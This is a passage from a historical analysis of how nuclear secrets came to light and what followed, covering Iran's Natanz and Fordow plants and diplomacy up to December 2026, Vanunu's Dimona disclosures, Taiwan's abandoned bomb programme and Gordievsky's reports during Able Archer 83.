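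The IAEA's 35-nation board at first reacted mildly. In *Statement by the Board, 19 June 2003* (2003), the chairwoman praised the inspectors and said members shared ElBaradei's concern. The board also encouraged Iran not to put nuclear material into the pilot plant at Natanz. Within a week, Iran fed uranium gas into its first centrifuge there.

The IAEA board was much firmer on 12 September. In its resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the board recalled Iran's failures to report, called on Iran to suspend enrichment, and gave it until the end of October to account fully for its past work. If Iran missed the deadline, the board would probably find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

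The British, French and German foreign ministers flew to Tehran ten days before the deadline. In the Tehran Declaration of 21 October, Iran promised to cooperate fully with the IAEA, to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and to suspend enrichment voluntarily. The Europeans said the IAEA could then resolve the matter, which implied keeping it away from the Security Council. They also said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology.

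### How the suspension came apart

The declaration left the IAEA to define what Iran had suspended, and the two sides soon disagreed over whether Iran could still make centrifuge parts if it didn't run the machines. In February 2004, Iran agreed to stop making and assembling the parts as well. Inspectors then learned that it had left a more advanced centrifuge design out of its supposedly complete account. The IAEA's board rebuked Iran in June, and Iran went back to making parts.

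The Paris Agreement of November 2004 closed most of these gaps. It listed the activities that Iran would suspend, including the manufacture of centrifuges and the conversion of uranium into the gas they use. Under the agreement, the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation. The two sides would negotiate a long-term arrangement with "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, in return for firm guarantees of economic and technological cooperation and commitments on security.

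The phrase "objective guarantees" hid the main disagreement. The Europeans thought the only real guarantee was for Iran to give up enrichment. Iranian negotiators meant inspections and limits on an enrichment plant that would keep running, and in the spring of 2005 they proposed starting with a small plant. Neither side changed its position much. The Europeans could offer little on security without the United States, which was not part of the talks.

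On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart uranium conversion at Isfahan. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won the presidential election but had not yet taken office, so the breakdown of the talks was not simply the work of a new hardline president. Iran rejected a European offer a few days later and restarted the plant.

The IAEA had reported earlier violators, such as Iraq and North Korea, without much delay. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt, divisions over the Iraq war helped slow the decision on Iran by the IAEA's board, which prided itself on acting by consensus. In September 2005, the board abandoned consensus and found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Iran resumed enrichment work at Natanz in January 2006, and in February the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The first sanctions followed in December.

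### Did the invasion of Iraq move Tehran?

The obvious rival explanation for the Tehran Declaration is that Iran feared an American attack. American troops took Baghdad in April 2003, in a war that Washington had justified by claims of hidden weapons programmes, and President Bush had already grouped Iran with Iraq in an "axis of evil". In May a proposal for wide-ranging talks with Iran, including on its nuclear work, reached Washington through the Swiss ambassador in Tehran. People still dispute how much of the proposal Iran's leaders had approved, but its timing is hard to explain without the invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration did not take it up.

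Some of the dates don't fit this explanation. Iran told the IAEA about its new facilities in September 2002, and Khatami's speech and the first visit also came before the invasion. American troops were already gathering in the Gulf by February, so fear may have played a part in the speech and the visit. But Iran started up its first centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003, after Baghdad had fallen, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the city's fall frightened it into giving up enrichment. It agreed to suspend enrichment only after the September resolution set a deadline.

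Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiating team, explained the decision in a 2004 speech to a council of senior officials, which an Iranian journal later published. He treated the September resolution and the danger of Security Council involvement as the immediate problem. He also said that Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans, and that the calm the talks created had allowed it to finish the work. One of his deputies, Hossein Mousavian, told Iranian television in August 2005 that negotiating with Europe had gained Iran about a year to complete the Isfahan plant.

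Both men were defending themselves against critics at home who thought they had given away too much, so they had a reason to make the talks sound like a clever delay. But Iran did build the Isfahan plant, and it had already learned how to convert uranium by the time the Paris Agreement stopped the work.

The best evidence for the power of exposure is a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, in which American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted a secret nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They judged that Iran stopped this programme and suspended enrichment mainly in response to international scrutiny and pressure caused by the exposure of its undeclared work. The IAEA later reached a similar view of the timing, though it found that some weapons-related research had continued after 2003. The estimate is an outside judgement of Iranian motives, and most of its evidence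 is still secret. It is somewhat more credible because the agencies mainly credited exposure, even though President Bush would have welcomed a finding that the Iraq war had caused the halt.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Iran's leaders feared the Security Council more because the arguments there over Iraq had ended in an invasion. The war also gave the Europeans a motive to negotiate. France and Germany had opposed it and Britain had joined it, but all three wanted to show that diplomacy could deal with the next case. By 2005 the American army was tied down by an insurgency, and Iran had less to fear from refusing. So Iraq probably affected how much Iran conceded and for how long. But without the exposure of Natanz and the inspections that followed, the September resolution would probably have had nothing to address.

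### Fordow, where governments went first

In September 2009 Western leaders exposed another enrichment plant themselves. It was inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French intelligence had been watching it for some time. On 21 September Iran sent the IAEA a short letter about a new pilot plant, apparently because it had realised Fordow had been discovered. Four days later President Obama, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, revealed the plant together at a summit in Pittsburgh.

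| | Natanz, 2002 | Fordow, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Who told the public | An exile group | Three Western leaders |
| What they said it was for | Fuel production | Enrichment |
| State of the plant | Unfinished, no uranium gas | Unfinished, no uranium gas |
| First visit by inspectors | After six months | After one month |
| Next agreement | Suspension, after 14 months | Fuel swap in principle, within a week |
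| What became of it | Lasted about two years, with gaps | Collapsed within weeks |

This was the kind of coercive disclosure that Riemer and Sobelman study, and in some ways it worked better than the press conference. The leaders had the facts right and had briefed the IAEA beforehand. Iran argued that it had gone back to the old 180-day rule in 2007 and so had reported Fordow early. The IAEA replied that a country could not drop the stricter rule on its own.

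The disclosure did not open talks, because Iran had already agreed to meet the major powers in Geneva on 1 October. At that meeting Iran accepted in principle a plan to send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor. The plan met opposition in Tehran and soon collapsed. The disclosure did help Western governments build a coalition. In June 2010 Russia and China voted for much tougher UN sanctions. Fordow had made it harder for them to defend Iran, though it was only one of several reasons for their votes.

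### From the 2015 deal to December 2026

No new revelation preceded the largest agreement. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman while Ahmadinejad was still president, and the talks sped up after Rouhani, who had negotiated for Iran in 2003, won the presidency in 2013. Under the deal of July 2015, Iran could keep about 5,000 centrifuges running at Natanz, but agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. Inspectors got much wider access, and Iran got relief from sanctions. The Europeans had in effect accepted the kind of guarantee that Iran had offered in 2005, when it had far fewer centrifuges to bargain with.

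President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, a week after Israel publicised nuclear archives that its agents had stolen from Iran. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then broke them step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into them since, and it has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

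A wider war began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a ceasefire in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran would, at a minimum, have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Within days the two governments were arguing about inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head signalled his staff would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted that they could do so only after a final deal. The deadline for that deal passed on 17 August without enough progress.

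In November, the IAEA could report inspections for the previous quarter only at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The same month, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the country would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In early December, Trump said Washington no longer needed an agreement, according to Benari's *Trump* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that talks were still possible if the Americans were serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, an Iranian naval commander vowed to break the American blockade.

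The IAEA now knows less about Iran's enriched uranium than it did before the strikes. An insider who could say where several hundred kilograms of it have gone would arguably have more to reveal than the exiles did in 2002, when the question was what Iran was building at a known site.

### What the exposure can take credit for

The public first learned the location of Natanz in August 2002, but the American government already knew it, and the IAEA probably did too. Some other governments may not have known it. According to the headline of Hibbs's article, Washington did not brief the group of countries that export nuclear equipment until October. The name of the front company may have been more useful to the inspectors than the location, though they might have found the name without help.

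The evidence that exposure changed Iran's decisions is indirect but fairly good. In his speech, Rouhani tied the suspension to the board's resolution, which resulted from what inspectors found after the site became public. The American estimate of 2007 draws the same connection. It is less clear that the press conference was necessary. Washington had already given the IAEA the coordinates, so inspectors might well have reached Natanz anyway, perhaps a year or so later and with less pressure on Iran to answer them. By then the pilot plant could have been running, which would have strengthened Iran's bargaining position.

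Several other things changed at the same time, most importantly the invasion of Iraq. The invasion made the threat of referral more frightening for a while and gave three European governments a reason to offer Iran a way to avoid it.

All four outcomes followed in some form. Private and public pressure began within months, and talks with the Europeans ran from 2003 to 2005 and produced two agreements. Iran mostly kept its centrifuges idle from late 2003 until January 2006, but it made parts for more of them during some of that time and finished the plant at Isfahan. If the American agencies were right about the halt to organised weapons work, it may have lasted much longer, though Iran never admitted doing such work.

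## Mordechai Vanunu and the Dimona disclosures of 1986

In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published an account of Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant, with photographs, from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked there for about nine years. His evidence was far better than what the Iranian exiles would offer in 2002, but no government opened talks with Israel about its weapons as a result. Unlike Iran, Israel had never joined the NPT or accepted safeguards on the plant, and its main ally, the United States, had decided years earlier to stop pressing it.

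### How the newspaper checked his story

Vanunu worked at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. France had built a reactor there and an underground plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel. *Revealed*, the newspaper's own report (Hounam 1986), says Vanunu smuggled a camera into the plant and took more than 60 photographs. Security officers were worried about his contacts with Arab students at the university in Beersheba, where he studied philosophy part-time. In November 1985 the centre laid him off with 180 others to save money.

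Peter Hounam, the lead reporter for the Sunday Times, flew to Australia to meet Vanunu, spent two weeks checking his information in Sydney and brought him back to London. The paper had reason to be careful, because it had recently published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific flaws in his account. He found that the flow rates Vanunu quoted matched the amounts of plutonium he described. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript, and concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least a decade.

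Vanunu disappeared from London at the end of September. The reporter, Hounam, recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that at a tense meeting on 4 October, the paper's senior political columnist called the story a probable hoax. The editor, Andrew Neil, published it the next day anyway. By then an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had lured Vanunu abroad, and he was in chains on a ship to Israel.

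Mossad had seized him in Rome, according to Arms Control Today's *Vanunu Released From Prison*. An Israeli court convicted him of treason in a closed trial, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in April 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

### Where the figure of 100 to 200 warheads came from

Vanunu's evidence led the scientists to an estimate far above most earlier ones. The UN Secretary-General's 1987 report, *Israeli nuclear armament*, gives two of the lower estimates. MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, cited two others, from the CIA and the proliferation expert Leonard Spector. The exception was an American television report, which Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) mentions.

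| Source of the estimate | Date | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| UN experts | 1980 | 10–15 |
| CIA, reportedly | 1981 | 10–20 |
| UN report | 1985 | 15–20 |
| Spector | 1985 | 20–25, plus one or two that year |
| NBC television | July 1985 | At least 100 |
| *Sunday Times* scientists | October 1986 | 100–200 |

Two changed assumptions explain the jump. The UN's experts had thought Dimona originally made 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year and that one bomb needed about that much, which gives roughly one bomb a year. Vanunu's flow rates implied 40 kilograms a year, and the newspaper's scientists assumed a more efficient design that needed only 4 kilograms per bomb, which gives ten bombs a year.

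Ten bombs a year for 20 years makes 200, the top of the range. But Vanunu started work there in 1977, and he said the reactor's power had risen twice before he arrived. The plant therefore probably made less plutonium in its early years, so the lower half of the range is more likely. The UN report noted that some British experts found his technical information incontestable but doubted other parts of his account. The Israeli historian Avner Cohen says more recent estimates, based on leaks from American intelligence, are around 100 bombs or fewer.

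### Opacity and the bargain with Washington

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity. Cohen's *Israel* (2008) explains the policy as a compromise. After the Holocaust, Israel's leaders wanted a weapon of last resort, but they also feared that an open arsenal would push their neighbours to build one too. If both sides had the bomb, a small country would be worse off than its larger enemies.

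The policy also depends on an understanding with the United States. The National Security Archive (2006) published declassified American papers that show how it came about. In 1969 senior officials wanted to stop Israel from completing a weapon, but President Nixon refused to use deliveries of Phantom jets as leverage. That July, American officials asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, whether Israel would sign the NPT and what it meant by its promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region, but he gave no answers.

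Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, then met alone on 26 September. No written record is available, but later papers suggest she promised not to test a weapon, declare it or make it visible. The White House eased its pressure. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT, and the Americans later ended their annual visits to Dimona. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

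Vanunu made the arsenal much more visible, but Israel's government had not declared anything and could keep its side of the bargain by disowning him. On the day of publication, Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet that Israel would "not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area", according to *Peres* (1986), a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. The ministers did not discuss the matter further.

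### Washington, the United Nations and the IAEA

The American response is easy to tie to Vanunu because it came after a reporter asked about the article. JTA's *U.S. Urges Israel to Accept Safeguards and Inspection for Its Nuclear Facilities* reports that State Department spokesman Charles Redman repeated a long-standing request for Israel to accept safeguards. He would not comment on whether Israel had warheads. Britain's main public complaint was about Vanunu himself. A Home Office minister called it "unsatisfactory" that Israel would not explain how Vanunu had got there, according to JTA's *Shamir Remains Mum on Reports That Israel Was a Conduit*.

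Arab governments acted within a week. On 10 October Oman's ambassador, writing for the Arab states at the UN, asked the General Assembly to add Israeli nuclear weapons to its agenda. The letter (Al-Ansi, *Israeli nuclear armament*, 1986) cites the *Sunday Times* and Vanunu by name, so the request was certainly linked to his disclosures. On 4 December the Assembly condemned Israel's refusal to renounce nuclear weapons by 95 votes to 2, with 56 abstentions (United Nations, *Israeli nuclear armament*, 1986).

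But the UN General Assembly had passed a very similar resolution a year earlier. That resolution passed by 101 votes to 2, with 47 abstentions (United Nations, 1986), so support fell slightly after the disclosures. In June 1987 the Secretary-General said the UN still had no conclusive evidence that Israel possessed nuclear weapons.

Governments at the IAEA had been criticising Israel since it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In a resolution of 25 September 1987, IAEA members said they were "deeply alarmed by recent information" about Israeli nuclear weapons and demanded safeguards on all of Israel's nuclear facilities (IAEA, 1987). The vote was 48 to 29, with 12 abstentions. The resolution doesn't name Vanunu, but he was almost certainly the main source of the alarm. Israel had no legal duty to comply and kept Dimona closed to inspectors.

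### Norway's heavy water

Only the dispute with Norway over heavy water forced Israel to give anything up. Norway had sold Israel 20 tons of it in 1959 and one more ton in 1970. Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of it into plutonium. Israel had promised to use the water peacefully and to allow inspections, but Norway had inspected the water only once, in 1961, two years before the Dimona reactor started.

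Gary Milhollin, who directed a research group on nuclear exports called the Wisconsin Project, made those promises public on 10 November 1986. He says in the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water* that he timed his study to follow Vanunu's disclosures. Norway's foreign ministry rejected the findings. The next day, Norway voted against asking the Security Council to investigate Israel's nuclear activities, according to the United Nations committee report *Israeli nuclear armament*.

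Milhollin then wrote for Norwegian newspapers and briefed members of parliament. In February 1987, a week after a critical documentary on state radio, the government said it would ask Israel to let the IAEA inspect the water. JTA's *Israel Rejects Request That It Clarify for the Iaea the Use It* (1987) reports that Norway made the request "in connection with the case of Mordechai Vanunu". Peres refused, telling the Norwegian prime minister that Israel could not trace individual shipments. Israel also considered the IAEA biased.

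A 1988 compromise would have let Norwegians see about nine tons of heavy water, away from Dimona, with no guarantee that it had come from Norway. An Israeli delegation initialled the agreement in Norway that June, but the chairman of the Norwegian parliament's foreign relations committee opposed it, and it collapsed. Later that year, after a television documentary, Norway permanently ended its heavy water exports. In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tons, which it said was all that remained. The return ended Norway's right to inspect, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*.

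Israel's figure looks low. Milhollin's *Foreign Policy* article gives a normal loss of about 0.5% a year for such reactors, which would have left more than 18 tons. Dimona would have had to lose about 2.5% a year to have only 10.5 tons left, though a Norwegian nuclear scientist said at the time that such losses were possible. Either way, Israel kept the plutonium it had already made.

Milhollin, who was a participant, gives his own campaign most of the credit. He probably deserves much of it, since Vanunu had revealed nothing about Norway's contract. But Vanunu's account of a working bomb factory made it much harder for the government to maintain that the water was being used peacefully. The dispute depended on both the evidence and a promise that Israel could be shown to have broken.

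### The campaign for a weapons-free zone

Egypt was campaigning for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East long before Vanunu's disclosures, and jointly proposed one with Iran in 1974. Israel supported the idea at the UN from 1980, but insisted that its neighbours first recognise it and make peace. Egypt wanted Israel to join the NPT without waiting for either. Cohen points out that Israel's position let it reject the NPT without admitting it had a weapons programme.

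If the disclosures had changed Egypt's policy, the change should have appeared at the UN and the IAEA. Egypt voted for the 1986 resolution in committee, but it did not sponsor that text or the IAEA's 1987 resolution. In 1990 President Hosni Mubarak widened the proposed zone to cover chemical and biological weapons as well, which suggests Dimona was not his only concern.

The campaign's largest success came in 1995, when the NPT's members had to decide whether to make the treaty permanent. Arab governments were reluctant to do so while Israel stayed outside it. As part of the bargain, the conference adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a zone free of all weapons of mass destruction and urged every state in the region to join the NPT, without naming Israel. The deadline for extending the treaty explains the timing far better than Vanunu's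 disclosures nine years earlier. Vanunu may have made Arab negotiators less willing to let the subject drop, but that is a guess. UN conferences on the zone began in 2019 without Israel, and the zone has not been established.

### Why so little followed

Part of the explanation is that Israel was outside the NPT, so inspectors had no breach to investigate at Dimona and the IAEA's board had no case to send to the Security Council. The Norwegian dispute supports this explanation, because the contract was a rare case where Israel had accepted an obligation over Dimona, and in that case it had to give something back.

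American policy mattered at least as much. Cohen argues that the United States protected Israel in international forums and influenced how other Western governments treated its bomb. He finds that only Norway's government made a political issue of Vanunu's disclosures, and only because the opposition forced it to. During that dispute, American officials said they supported Norway "in principle" but did not get involved. Decades later, Leonard Weiss, an American proliferation expert, was still calling for an end to Washington's public silence in *A double-flash from the past and Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2018).

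Israel's rivals had also assumed for years that the bomb existed. In the mid-1970s, 62% of Israelis in a poll cited by MERIP already believed their country had it. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, a 1987 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the revelations as "not entirely new", although they now had an identifiable source. In Fearon's terms, disagreements about land, recognition and who should disarm first kept Israel and its neighbours from a deal, rather than uncertainty about the bomb. Vanunu's photographs could not settle those disagreements.

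The disclosures may have helped Israel by making its deterrent more credible. *Heavy Water Cheaters* raised the possibility that Israel had planted the story as "the political equivalent of a nuclear test". Vanunu's kidnapping and long prison sentence make that unlikely, but Israel could have benefited from a leak it did not want. Cohen thinks the unacknowledged bomb helped persuade Arab states to accept Israel's existence. His main example, Egypt's peace with Israel, came before Vanunu's disclosures, so it shows at most that the bomb deterred people who already believed it existed.

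Vanunu gave later campaigners an insider's testimony and an estimate of 100 to 200 warheads, which became standard. Iraq quoted Taylor's verdict to the UN in 1987, and Milhollin built on the disclosures in Norway. These uses suggest a larger effect, but outside Norway the campaigners mostly won votes and publicity. Weiss based his appeal on new evidence about a suspected nuclear test in 1979, and mentioned Vanunu only as an example of how Israel punishes people who reveal its secrets.

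### What was new, and what it changed

Vanunu's disclosures revealed the size and sophistication of the arsenal to the public and to many experts. The United States, which had the most influence over Israel, already knew that the bomb existed, but it is unclear how much of the detail American intelligence had.

Documents connect Vanunu to the Arab request at the UN and to Norway's request for an inspection. The publicly available American papers stop in 1975, so they can't show what officials privately thought of him, but Washington's public position stayed the same. In Norway, pressure from parliament and Milhollin's discovery of the inspection rights coincided with the disclosures and were probably just as necessary for the inspection request.

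Norway's dispute with Israel over heavy water produced all four outcomes on a small scale. Norway put pressure on Israel, negotiated for about three years, signed an agreement and got back half of its heavy water. Public criticism of Israel over its nuclear weapons had begun before Vanunu's disclosures, and Israel entered no talks about giving the weapons up.

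## Two informants who changed policy without a treaty: Chang Hsien-yi and Oleg Gordievsky

In the 1980s Chang Hsien-yi, a Taiwanese colonel, told the CIA about the nuclear bomb that Taiwan was trying to build. The United States took him out of the country in January 1988 and made Taiwan close the programme within months, though it had done nothing about Israel after Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures. A few years earlier Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, had reported that Moscow feared a nuclear attack from the West. Some people credit his reports with softening President Reagan's policy. Like Vladimir Pasechnik after them, both men informed a foreign government in secret.

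### Taiwan's bomb on demand

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. According to NDTV, Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, started a secret nuclear weapons programme two years later. The programme centred on a research reactor from Canada that was officially civilian and open to inspectors. Taiwan also needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

Taiwan didn't plan to keep a stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, says that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military thought it could hold out no longer than that against a Chinese attack. The island was too small for an underground test, so engineers relied on computer simulations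 and high-explosive experiments. Without warheads or tests, the programme left little for satellites to photograph, which made an insider unusually valuable.

Washington had been suspicious for a decade. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes a formal American protest in 1976, after which Taiwan promised to give up all reprocessing. In early 1977 inspectors found suspicious activity at the nuclear institute, and Taiwan accepted American demands to redirect its research. In 1978 American visitors found signs of a secret enrichment project, and Washington protested again. Although Taiwan depended heavily on the United States throughout, it kept making promises and then looking for ways around them.

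### Chang's evidence and the closure of 1988

Chang, who was deputy director of the nuclear institute, has explained his motives in slightly different ways. At a book launch reported by the Taipei Times (2017), he said he had worried that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons". He later told CNN that informing the CIA was good for the people of Taiwan and that building such weapons made no sense to him, since "we are all Chinese". By his own account, he was a whistleblower as well as a defector, although he took his complaint to a foreign intelligence service.

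His most important information seems to have concerned a fairly large reprocessing plant that Taiwan was building in secret. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), relaying a New York Times report of that March, says Washington learned of the project from him. According to the Institute, an earlier source was probably informing the Americans in the 1970s, although many people have assumed that Chang was already a spy then.

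The Reagan administration decided to act in 1987, when President Chiang Ching-kuo was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. American officials feared, much as Chang did, that General Hau would seize power and order a bomb. According to an article in the National Security Archive's collection, Chang's information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could have traced it to him. The CIA therefore took him to the United States in January 1988. In March Taiwan's defence minister disclosed a warrant for Chang's arrest, and Taipei newspapers speculated that he had fled with blueprints (the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988)).

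Washington sent officials to shut down the research reactor, the reprocessing plant and any other work that could contribute to a weapon. By 24 March, Taiwan had reportedly stopped building the plant and shut down a reactor, while still denying that it had ever planned a bomb. It sent 50 trucks to fill the plant with concrete and make it unusable, which took most of the island's concrete output for the day. The Institute says Taiwan completed the basic steps in less than a year, though removing most of the used reactor fuel took longer.

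### Why Taiwan could not refuse

Taiwan bought enriched uranium for its power stations with American consent, needed imports for its defence and civil industries, and had no other powerful protector against China. If it had refused, it could have lost the uranium, the imports and American protection. Washington didn't have to offer a treaty, limit its own weapons or admit Taiwanese inspectors in return.

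The closure also avoided the danger that Coe and Vaynman see in inspections, because Taiwan opened its sites to its protector, the United States, while its enemy, China, took no part. The Institute says Washington and Beijing exchanged some information about Taiwan's nuclear work at meetings called "Opera Organizations". But Taiwan gave up the programme without reaching any agreement with China.

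Dependence can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan had also depended on the United States in the 1970s, and so did Israel, which Washington chose not to press. The 1977 agreement had left Taiwan's reactor running and contained ambiguities that Taiwan could exploit. By 1987, Washington had evidence of a particular building, a reason to hurry, and the will to demand that the reactor be closed.

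Washington already had a general suspicion, but Chang's details were new. A contemporary press report and the Institute's later research both connect the secret plant to the American demand, though the Institute calls the plant only one of several factors. Another was the approaching change of leader in Taipei, and Washington might have acted on that alone, with a vaguer demand. Private pressure led directly to compliance, which has lasted 38 years. The Institute recommends similar pressure on Iran and North Korea, but neither government relies on Washington for its survival, and the Institute concedes that few countries are as exposed to outside pressure as Taiwan was.

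### What Gordievsky reported

Gordievsky's reports revealed that Soviet officials feared their rival, whereas most weapons secrets reveal strength. This makes the reports the closest historical parallel to a leaked memo in which an AI laboratory's staff admit they are frightened, though the staff would be afraid of their own system rather than a rival.

In 1981 the KGB began an intelligence effort called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to spot preparations for a surprise Western strike. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists some of the signs officers were to look for, including unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Gordievsky later said that his London colleagues had doubted the threat, and that some of their reports might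 have fed Moscow's fear anyway.

US-Soviet relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. From 7 to 11 November NATO ran Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the orders for using nuclear weapons. In its fictional scenario, a war that began in Yemen had spread to Europe (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). According to Gordievsky, Moscow telegraphed its stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a real attack might have begun.

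### From London to Washington

In March 1984, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reached no firm conclusion about Soviet fears, but thought some Soviet officials might have mistaken NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise for a real threat. The National Security Archive's *British Documents Confirm UK Alerted US to Danger of Able Archer 83* (2013) reproduces some of the correspondence that followed. The cabinet secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, was more worried than the committee. He told Margaret Thatcher that the Soviet reaction had involved real alerts, taken place over a major Soviet holiday, and been confined to the area the exercise covered. Thatcher ordered officials to find a way to raise the matter with the Americans. In May they drafted a paper proposing that NATO routinely tell Moscow about exercises involving nuclear weapons.

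The Americans were less impressed. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that when the British ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, its intelligence bureau wrote a sceptical account meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that London was using the scare to get Reagan to tone down his speeches and delay the missiles.

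That May an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The Soviet government had been saying publicly that it feared one, and the analysts treated this as propaganda, much as Fearon's theory predicts. A secret source should have been harder to dismiss, but the analysts argued that the propaganda had spread through the Soviet security services and that human sources were repeating it. An informant can sincerely report what his colleagues believe even if they picked it up from their own government's propaganda.

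The CIA's director, William Casey, was less sure. In June 1984 he told Reagan that the Soviet military measures had been expensive, which added "a dimension of genuineness" to the talk of fear. This fits Fearon's account, in which costly actions are more convincing than words. Jones and colleagues report that Reagan called the events "really scary".

Secrecy also limited who heard the warning. Washington gave its NATO allies a version of the May estimate that left out Able Archer. Nate Jones, who has led the effort to declassify the papers, thinks Washington did this partly to protect Gordievsky and partly to keep West Germany from wavering over the missiles.

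### How frightened was Moscow?

The main evidence for a dangerous scare is a February 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. They found that the Soviet Union had put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter, stopped most flights for a week and flown more than 36 intelligence missions. The board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

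It began the review because of a complaint from General Leonard Perroots, who had been the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise. His memo appears in a State Department *Editorial Note*. On 5 November 1983 he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on alert. One squadron got permission to leave off its jamming pods because of a weight problem, and his analysts thought this meant it was carrying live weapons that it had never loaded before. When asked whether American forces should raise their own alert, Perroots advised waiting. A month later he read in a second report that the alert had included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately. He wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known.

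The National Security Archive (2013) also disputes that the exercise was routine, and points to at least four new features. The wider manoeuvres that autumn included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence.

Miles answers with evidence from the Eastern bloc. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in little more than a page. The Politburo did not discuss it at its next two meetings, on 15 and 24 November. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported a missile attack in September, the General Staff immediately accepted that it was an error, which would have been unlikely if they were expecting an attack. Miles also argues that writers have cited one another in circles, and that most of the claims go back to Gordievsky.

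| Evidence | Jones and the 1990 review | Miles and other sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet air alert | Some units were preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack | A normal response to large exercises |
| End of the alert | By 11 November, when the exercise finished | 9 November, as its nuclear phase began |
| RYaN | Raised the alarm in Moscow | An unfinished research project |
| KGB telegram | A sign of fear about an attack | Probably rumours that Gordievsky misread |
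| Leadership | Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill, which added to the danger | No sign that he or the Politburo treated it as a crisis |

Both bodies of evidence are incomplete. American intercepts show what Soviet units did, but not what their commanders believed. The East European papers show what Moscow's allies thought, but Moscow may not have told them everything. The KGB's archives remain closed, and retired Soviet generals may not want to admit that they panicked over an exercise. Jones adds that censors have blacked out many of the Soviet military actions in the 1990 review, and that the fullest British report was still secret when he wrote in 2017.

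Miles is right that Gordievsky's telegram and the supposed importance of RYaN are weak evidence of a war scare. But the evidence for the air alert came from intercepts, and Perroots noted that Gordievsky knew nothing about the alert. Miles also accepts that some units raised their readiness, and the 1990 board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Most likely, Soviet commanders took real precautions and the leadership feared a surprise attack in general but did not expect one that week.

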